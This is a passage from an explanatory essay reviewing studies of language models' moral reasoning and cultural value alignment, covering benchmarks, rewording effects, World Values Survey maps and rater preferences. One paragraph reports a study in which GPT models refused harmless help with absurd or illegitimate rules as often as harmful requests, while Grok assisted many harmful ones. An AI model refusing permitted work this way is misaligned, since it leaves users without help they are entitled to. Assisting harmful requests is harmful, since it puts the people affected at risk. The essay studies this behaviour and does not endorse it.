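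*MoReBench* includes a rough human comparison. To check their criteria, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for 30 scenarios. Their answers averaged 0.53 or 0.55 out of 1, depending on which conclusion the experts defended. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so this doesn't show that models reason better than experts, but a score of 70 out of 100 may be quite good.

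Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the criteria were too specific. When they had GPT-5.4 rewrite 44% of them to be more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4 was one of the 13, but every model gained between 17 and 21 points, so bias towards its own answers can't explain much of the rise. More worryingly, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, now scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2. Either a small model can analyse these dilemmas about as well as a large one, or the new criteria are too lenient to show the difference.

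Zhu and Lazar's results are good evidence that models know which considerations people raise. But a model could list considerations without using them to judge a case, and Zhu and Lazar say they haven't settled whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

### Does rewording still change the verdict?

In 2022, Albrecht and colleagues tested models that are now long obsolete and showed that, despite "superhuman" scores on ethics tests, the models reversed their answers when someone reworded a question without changing its moral content.

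*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a much larger test, using models from 2024 and 2025. The test used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. After another model edited the posts, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault.

Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather in the story, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about what we would expect from chance, because 4% to 13% of the verdicts on unedited posts changed when the models were simply run again. By this measure, the simplest rewording was no longer a serious problem. But telling the story from a different point of view or without the forum's usual language changed 24.3% of the verdicts.

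Some of those changes may be reasonable. If I tell you about my own quarrel, you may suspect that I have left out the worst of what I did, but you have less reason to suspect this when someone neutral tells the story. Another edit added that the narrator had reacted this way before, which made the models blame the narrator more. This seems fair, since a pattern of bad behaviour is often morally relevant. The verdicts were also least stable in ambiguous cases, where a small edit might change a thoughtful person's mind too.

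The effect of the instructions is harder to excuse, because their order has no bearing on who was at fault. The researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, or left them out and let the model respond freely. Only 35.7% of the verdicts were the same in all three conditions. Part of the disagreement may come from sorting the free responses into five categories, since two people who tried this agreed on only 66% of them. But even the two conditions with instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

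Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which emotional but irrelevant stories shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. MORPH-1K used stories from that study and found that models' lists of relevant features hardly changed. The results may differ because the studies used different models and cases. But if both results hold for the same model, a story can change its verdict while it lists the same considerations, so something else must be affecting its judgement.

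*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models with stable moral preferences in text became less reliable when the same choice was shown as an image.

### When a relevant detail changes

A model could pass every test of this kind by never changing its verdict, so we also need to know whether the verdict changes when it should. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes two studies by his group that bear on this.

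One study tested requests for help in getting around rules, including some where the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate and helping would harm nobody, and others where refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both cases, while xAI's Grok helped with many of the harmful requests as well as the harmless ones. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. Lazar attributes the failures to post-training rather than a lack of ability. A GPT model might well explain correctly why a rule is absurd and still refuse to help, in which case it recognises the relevant consideration but doesn't act on it.

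The other study used relevant details that vary by degree. The researchers wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the one before, and had models choose between these and unrelated statements. For example, if a model chooses saving ten people over some alternative, it should choose saving a hundred over that alternative at least as often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a base model. This suggests that post-training makes a model's judgements much more coherent, though still far from perfectly so.

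### People also invent reasons

Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once. They use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students called it wrong and gave reasons, such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many students gave up their reasons but kept their verdict. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and concluded that people usually judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

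Models seem to do something similar. MINT Lab describes a study by Samway and colleagues that gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which you can save some people by letting others die. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and more to consequences when they explained it afterwards. It may seem unfair to hold this against models if people's explanations are also unreliable.

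Haidt's interpretation is open to question. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many participants didn't believe the siblings would escape harm, which is a good reason to condemn what they did. Even if Haidt is right, his results would show only that people often can't say why they judge as they do. Their judgements may still respond to what matters. Someone who pulls a child out of the road is responding to the danger even if they can't state a moral principle. Moral competence, as Haas and colleagues define it, requires responding to the relevant considerations, but not giving an accurate account of doing so. People often meet this standard, and a model could meet it while giving poor explanations.

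People aren't especially coherent either. MINT Lab also reports a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, in which the abstract values a model endorsed explained 1% to 10% of the variation in its judgements about particular cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Lazar accepts that people are often incoherent, but points out that courts, other people's reactions and a shared psychology keep human behaviour within limits. Models don't yet have equivalents of all of these, and he sees no reason why we should aim only for AI that matches people, failings included.

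It seems right to hold people and models to the same standard, which means giving people the same tests. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each model's verdicts with its own earlier ones, so we can't say whether people would have been more consistent. But the same score can be better evidence of moral competence in a person than in a model. No person has read millions of moral verdicts, so we have less reason to suspect imitation when a person judges Omar's case well.

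### What causes the verdict?

Behavioural tests work by ruling out shortcuts. If a model ignores the burglars at the bakery but takes account of the ones in Omar's flat, it isn't just reacting to the word "burglars". Enough varied tests could make imitation an unlikely explanation, as they do when we judge whether a student has understood a subject. But the model may always be using a shortcut that nobody thought to test for, and that shortcut may fail only when the model is making real decisions.

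A model's stated reasons would help show moral competence if we knew they had produced its verdict. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed tested whether they had. *MoReBench* grades written reasoning but doesn't show that the final answer depends on it. Across the models tested, reasoning quality was only loosely related to answer quality, with a correlation of 0.47 after adjusting for length and 0.21 without adjusting. Neither correlation is clearly different from zero with so few models.

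We can test this by editing the reasoning. Suppose the model writes that Omar asked Leah never to surprise him and concludes that the lie is wrong. We could delete that step, or replace it with "Omar loves surprises", and let the model continue. If it reaches the same conclusion, the written reason probably had little effect on it. The model might still have relied on Omar's request, though, because the request is also in the story.

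To check that, researchers could change the model's representation of Omar's wishes without changing the text, as they have done with grammatical number. If the verdict changed, and judgements that don't depend on his wishes stayed the same, his wishes would be among the causes of the verdict. If the verdict stayed the same but his wishes still appeared in the model's explanation, that explanation would be a poor guide to its judgement. Similar experiments could also reveal influences missing from the explanation, such as the order of the instructions.

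Even then, a state that causes the right verdict might track what raters disapprove of rather than what is wrong. To separate the two, we would need cases where most raters are mistaken, and we would have to judge for ourselves that they are.

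## Values that depend on a culture

Some values are culturally embedded, meaning that their content and priority depend on a community's practices and situations. Office workers in Seoul might agree on one way to tell a manager she is wrong, and office workers in Dallas on quite another, without either group being mistaken. Most raters may therefore agree about a case only because they share a culture.

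Respect for superiors is a good example. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Korean e-mails to people higher up often begin with a remark about the season or the weather. A language model could state this fact. It could also reproduce Korean survey answers, such as how many people say that greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Or it could apply the value, by writing an e-mail that tells a Korean manager she is wrong in a way her colleagues would consider respectful. Neither the fact nor the survey predictions would help much in writing that e-mail.

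Researchers have mostly tested language models on cultural facts and survey answers, which are easy to score. Oh and colleagues think this reduces culture to trivia and questionnaires, and that everyday tasks such as e-mail also depend on culture.

### Twitches, winks and rules

Two boys each quickly close their right eye. One has a twitch, and the other is signalling to a friend. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz took this example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Thick Description*, the essay that opens *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), Geertz points out that the two movements are identical, so a camera could not tell them apart. A third boy might be making fun of the second one's wink. To know who is doing what, we have to know what these boys count as a signal and what each of them is up to. Geertz called an account that includes this a thick description, whereas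 a thin one would mention only the eyelids. (A thick description needn't evaluate anything, unlike a thick concept such as "cruel".)

A recording of what people do can also fail to show what they value. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous waters in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. Someone who recorded only the trades might conclude that the islanders were absurdly fond of jewellery. Kommers and colleagues compare this mistake to valuing a Super Bowl trophy by how much soup it holds. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski showed that the objects stood for achievement and social standing.

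Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules suggest that written rules would never be enough to convey a community's values. In his example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil thinks he is going on in the same way. The numbers he wrote up to 1,000 fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and then add 4". The teacher could explain the rule with another rule, but the pupil could misunderstand that one too. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule can't always depend on interpreting it. Following a rule is a practice, and people learn what counts as going on correctly through training and correction.

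If a father refuses an operation he needs, the rule "respect your elders" doesn't settle whether his daughter respects him by accepting his decision or by arguing with him. A longer rule would still not settle some other case that nobody had thought of. To the extent that there is an answer, it depends on what people in the community do, accept and criticise.

But appealing to practice doesn't remove the puzzle. McCullagh argues that a paradox like Wittgenstein's arises for practices, since everything a community has done so far is compatible with more than one way of continuing. Philosophers also disagree about whether the pupil's case challenges our ordinary idea of following a rule or only a mistaken theory of it.

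If values work like this, a model's ability to state a community's rules is very little evidence that it has learned the community's values. Learning from a finite number of examples doesn't count against the model, since children learn that way too. The important question is whether the model handles new cases as members of the community would, which we can find out only by testing it on them.

A model trained on text has an advantage over Geertz's camera, because people write "he winked" rather than "his right eyelid contracted". Kommers and colleagues argue that language models could help institutions use thick descriptions on a large scale, where they now rely on numbers such as test scores. Their argument sets aside whether the models understand what they process. But the descriptions in the training text come from whoever happened to write them, including outsiders who misread rituals.

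### Knowing a convention and using it

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests separately whether models can infer a user's cultural context and whether they apply it. It uses units of measurement, which are much simpler than values because they are standard within a country, so there is usually a right answer. The researchers created conversations for users from ten countries. For example, a user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac.com, a French shop, and then ask about the temperature in a picture. A model should give this user the answer as 40 °C, but give an American 104 °F.

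When asked, the models named the user's country correctly about 80% of the time with one clue and almost always with two. They chose the right unit much less often. When the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering, the better models did about as well with units as with countries. The models could therefore infer the country and match units to it, but often failed to combine the two steps unprompted.

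Miao and colleagues tested cheaper and smaller models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4, and the failure was greatest when the models answered without reasoning first. Models that reason by default may have less trouble. But units are about the easiest case, because they can be looked up in a table, unlike the respectful way to disagree with a manager.

*The Culture Within* (2026) reports that models also abandon a correct answer about a country when the prompt states a norm that contradicts it. They may be accepting the prompt too readily, because users and retrieved documents can be wrong or rely on stereotypes. The change may also be reasonable, since a user who says that nobody in her family waits for the eldest person to start eating is a better source on her family than the model is.

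### Ten questions and a map

Most research on the values of language models uses surveys designed for people. The best known is the World Values Survey, in which interviewers have questioned representative samples in 120 countries and territories. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to map the world's cultures. Their map is based on ten questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the importance of autonomy.

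To turn ten answers into a point on a map, researchers use principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of answers that vary most between respondents. The first combination gives the horizontal axis, from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance. The second gives the vertical axis, from traditional to secular. A country's position is the average of its people's positions. The distance between two points (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) is

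$$d = \sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (y_1 - y_2)^2}$$

The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in the answers, so a model could be right next to a country on the map and still answer several of the ten questions differently.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five of OpenAI's models on this map. The journal version (2024) covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers told each model, in these or similar words, to answer as "an average human being". All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland but 4.10 from Jordan.

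This was a mistake even if the models have no values of their own, because the average person doesn't answer like a Finn. Tao and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the training text, the English prompts and the American developers. They also tried "cultural prompting", telling the model that it was born and lives in a particular country.

| | GPT-4o's distance by default | Distance with cultural prompting |
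|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Average of 107 countries and territories | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Cultural prompting, which asks a model to answer as a person from a particular country would, brought GPT-4o's answers closer to local values for 71% of the countries and territories. For Finland, however, it moved the answers much further from local values than they were without the prompt. The model may have exaggerated traits it associates with Finns, although the distances alone can't show that.

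### How much of a position is noise?

A person who answered the same question differently each time, or whenever the interviewer sounded friendlier, would be hard to place on any map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models for this. They put the ten questions to each model in 30 versions, which combined a neutral, friendly or combative tone with ten descriptions of the respondent. They also repeated one version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

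$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how spread out a set of numbers is. The first is the spread of a model's answers over the repeated runs, which differ only in their random seed. The second is the spread over the 30 versions. The third, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal, is the spread of the 12 models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means the noise is greater than the signal.

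Three of the 120 combinations of model and question had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Of the other 117 combinations, 49 had a ratio above 1, and the highest was 5.56.

How many fail depends partly on the formula. Suppose that a model's seed noise on some question is 0.3, its prompt noise is 0.9 and the spread between models is 1.0. Adding the noises gives a ratio of 1.2, so the model fails. But independent sources of noise partly cancel out, and the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

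$$\frac{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.9^2}}{1.0} = \sqrt{0.90} \approx 0.95$$

With this alternative formula, the same model passes. Nguyen and Ahmad mention the alternative but say they chose the sum as a cautious upper limit on the noise. Using the sum lowers the risk of trusting a model wrongly, but it also makes models more likely to fail. The sum can be at most 1.41 times the other figure, so any ratio above 1.41 counts as a failure on either formula. Fourteen of the 117 combinations had ratios above 2, so at least 14 would still fail with the alternative formula, and possibly as many as 49.

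The name "cultural signal" is also misleading, because the spread between models need not reflect culture. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the signal would be close to zero and even slight noise would push the ratio above 1. Adding one model with unusual answers would make all the others look more reliable. A high ratio therefore means that we can't distinguish this model from the others on this question, but it doesn't show whether we could distinguish Jordan's values from Finland's.

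The effect of tone is easier to interpret. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when asked in a neutral tone (2.39 units). Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11. A model's position on the map can also stay stable while its answer to a single question changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings.

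Refusals cause a different problem, which led Nguyen and Ahmad to leave two models off the map. Llama 3.1 8B would not answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, would not answer the one about national pride. These are some of the questions that best distinguish one culture from another, and models that have learned to avoid controversy are likely to refuse them.

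Nguyen and Ahmad's results support the broad tilt that Tao and colleagues found but undermine confidence in the exact positions. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side, including four Chinese ones. They asked everything in English, and nine of the 12 models were small, so neither result necessarily holds for the best current models in other languages.

A stable answer isn't necessarily correct either. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) tested JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer option instead of generating text. Its answers to a values survey were almost perfectly repeatable. When it answered as a Saudi and as an American, the overall difference between the two sets of answers pointed in the same direction as the real one in all eight versions of the test. But the error was about 60% as large as the real difference,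 mainly because JEV reversed the two countries on long-term orientation.

### Changing the order of the options

To find out whether noise hides real cultural differences, we have to compare it with the differences between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made this comparison using 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Then they reversed the order of the answer options or had the model reply with a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers of leading models from 2024 and early 2025 by more than 0.114.

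Khan and colleagues also had models compare job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to express opposite values such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences on several of these values changed when they had to give reasons before their ratings. This instability may be less damaging than it looks, because people also judge differently when they have to justify themselves, and a judgement made after some thought may be better. It is harder to justify an answer that depends on whether "very important" is at the top or bottom of the list.

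An experiment by Khan and colleagues shows how easily a test's design can produce the values it appears to measure. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries more than others, based on which of two groups it chose to save. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a four-point scale with no neutral option and found a similar ranking of countries. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

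They take this as a warning against calling the ranking a deep bias, which seems right. But the neutral answers don't prove the model is unbiased. A person who says all lives matter equally may still favour some people when forced to choose, and so may a model that has learned to say the same thing.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether prompts could steer models towards a country's answers. With a standard prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the gap between different countries' answers. With a prompt optimised on real survey answers, this fell to 1.94. So the answers of people in another country would, on average, be a better guide to what Jordanians think than the answers of a model prompted to respond as a Jordanian.

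Part of that gap may come from comparing a single set of answers with an average. A country's average tends to be moderate because it combines many people's answers, while a model gives one definite answer to each question. A single Jordanian would probably also be further from the Jordanian average than the Lebanese average is. A fairer test would compare the model with individuals, or many different simulated Jordanians with many real ones.

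Khan and colleagues say they haven't shown such tests to be fundamentally invalid. One of their results suggests that models aren't uniquely hard to measure. When they grouped countries using only one or two dimensions of culture, the groups had little in common with those based on all six, whether the answers came from models or people.

### What prompting can do

Defenders can reply that a model's default answers matter less than what it can do when told which culture is relevant. A Finnish anthropologist may know a lot about Jordan without answering surveys as a Jordanian would. On this view, cultural prompting reveals knowledge that doesn't show in the default answers. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that cultural prompting helps open-weight models too, although their answers match some countries poorly even with optimised prompts.

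What the prompt asks the model to do also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of asking 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries. It measured the gap between each model's answer and people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, the first column gives this gap for the model's default answers in English, and the second gives it for the prompt being tested.

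| How the researchers asked GPT-5.4 | Default gap | Gap with this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| In the local language, without naming a country | 0.337 | 0.341 |
| Telling it that the user is from the country | 0.343 | 0.336 |
| Telling it to answer as a person from the country | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| Asking it to predict a person's answer | 0.343 | 0.270 |

Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only slightly with any prompt that named a country. This supports the comparison with the anthropologist, because most of the models contained more information about people's answers than they showed when they played a part.

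Some of the remaining gap, which looks large, is unavoidable because each model had to choose a single answer. If 62% of people choose one of several unordered options and the model chooses it too, the gap is still 0.38. The models got closer to people's answers on religion, gender roles and work, but had more trouble with democracy and trust in institutions.

Using the local language without naming a country made GPT-5.4 slightly worse and Qwen3 clearly worse. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) similarly warn in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model's skill in a language doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the values of that language's speakers. This is a problem for users who never state their nationality and expect the model to infer their values from the language they write in.

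Getting the average right may not be enough either. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave very similar answers for different countries, near the middle of almost every scale. Such answers can't be far from anyone's, but they lose most of the differences between countries.

People's values are also related to one another. In some societies, for example, people who want religion to have a larger role may also tend to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, checked whether models' answers are related in the same way. In one set-up, a small Mistral model's average answers differed from Americans' by about as much as Western countries' averages differ from one another. But the relationships between its answers differed from Americans' far more than those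 of any two countries in the study differed from each other. Each of the model's answers predicted the others better than a person's would. A simulated population like that could match every national average even if none of its members resembled a real citizen.

### When a questionnaire meets a situation

All these tests assume that survey answers are a good guide to people's values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on people in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* For their Re³Culture dataset, released in October 2026, they recruited more than 700 participants with long-standing ties to communities in China, Japan, South Korea or Singapore. Participants filled in standard values questionnaires. They then chose situations they considered realistic and culturally important, ranked the values that mattered in each one, and wrote what they thought was the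 right response.

The researchers could therefore check each person's questionnaire against the same person's judgements. Suppose Mei's questionnaire puts tradition above independence, but she ranks independence first when deciding whether to take a job abroad. Her questionnaire gives the wrong order for this pair of values. Across all such pairs, people's questionnaires gave the right order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

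The measured connection is remarkably weak, though the true one may be somewhat stronger. A language model translated the values that participants named into the questionnaire's ten categories, and it will have made some mistakes. Participants also ranked only the values they had picked as relevant, which may often have been close in importance. But the result makes sense if people rank values differently in different situations. In questions about law and social justice, participants gave more weight to conformity than to independence (0.201 against 0.153), but in questions about their own life choices, they gave independence about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 against 0.115).

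This helps defenders of language models answer one sceptical argument, that a model has no real values if it endorses one set in a survey and acts on another in a conversation. By that standard, many of the people in Re³Culture have no real values either. Tao and colleagues cite evidence that people's answers to values surveys are related to how they behave, but a relation that appears across whole societies can be nearly useless for predicting what Mei will do about the job.

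The same result also means the defenders can't rely on their easiest evidence. If Mei's questionnaire answers hardly predict how she ranks her values in a particular situation, then reproducing those answers perfectly doesn't show that a model could advise her about the job.

Yao and colleagues also had models simulate members of the four communities. Telling the models which culture to represent brought them closer to the real participants, as defenders would expect, but a random sample of real participants still represented the whole community better than the simulations did. The simulated people were too alike, and they resembled adults under 45 more than older adults. In Singapore, they were closer to the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. This unevenness matters because demographic groups within a culture differed from one another almost as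 much as the four cultures did (0.306 against 0.354 on the same scale).

Participants had reported both their own values and what they thought their community expected. In nearly all the cultures, the simulations were closer to these perceived expectations than to the participants' own values. We might expect this from systems trained on text, because people write much more about what "we Japanese" or "the Chinese" are supposed to value than about quietly disagreeing with it.

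### What preferences reveal

Developers often use people's preferences between responses in post-training. A model might pick up Japanese values if it is trained on enough comparisons by raters in Japan, but only if the raters' choices depend strongly enough on their values.

Yao and colleagues examined this with an older dataset called PRISM, in which people from many countries rated models' responses and explained their ratings in their own words. They used only conversations about values or controversial topics, where values should matter most. Even there, only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned factual accuracy. Many explanations gave several reasons. The share that mentioned values also did not rise steadily as the values expressed in the two responses in a pair grew further apart. It was 5.7%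 for the most similar quarter of the pairs, 15.5% for the next quarter and 10.4% for the most different quarter.

Suppose that raters in one community think adult children should support their parents, and they compare two replies to a man whose mother wants to move in. One reply encourages him to take her in but is rambling and vague. The other tells him to put himself first and is clear and well organised. Many raters may choose the second reply for its clarity. The training data record only their choices, so the scoring model may learn to reward advice that these raters disagree with. With enough comparisons in which clarity and values vary separately, the scoring model could learn to distinguish the two. But if the clearest replies usually express the values of one culture, perhaps because language models write best when they draw on English text, more comparisons of the same kind won't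 help.

The figure of 11.4% probably understates the influence of values, though. People may call advice helpful because it fits what they care about. Someone who believes he owes his mother a home won't find advice about setting boundaries very helpful. Values may therefore account for some of the 55.7% as well. This makes preferences better evidence of values than the lower figure suggests, but it's still no easier to work out which preferences reflect them.

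Ratings are also hard to compare across cultures. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters tended to choose the middle of a scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. A three out of five from a Japanese rater may therefore express as much approval as a four from an American. Having raters choose between two responses avoids this problem, but it still doesn't record the reasons for their choice.

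We can't reliably infer values from people's conclusions either. Two participants in Re³Culture, one from Singapore and one from China, agreed that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean participant was concerned about whether information is accurate and can be checked, while the Chinese participant was concerned about public safety and social order. They might well disagree about a story that is true but likely to cause panic. A model that had learned only their shared conclusion would have no basis for predicting that disagreement.

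Yao and colleagues recommend asking people directly which values guided their answer and in what order. In their study, a language model judged that 95.3% of participants' written responses fitted the values they had ranked. When the researchers swapped each person's top two values, the figure was still 84.5%. The responses therefore seem to be much better evidence of which values people had in mind than of the order of those values, which decides the hard cases.

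Asking for reasons also leaves developers to choose whose values to use. A woman in Singapore may believe that her neighbours expect children to follow their parents' wishes about a career, while she herself thinks children should decide. Most of her neighbours may privately agree with her. If developers train a model on what people believe their community expects, the model could enforce a norm that hardly anyone still holds. If they train it on what people personally endorse, it may give the woman's son advice that most people privately agree with but that still gets him into trouble with his family.
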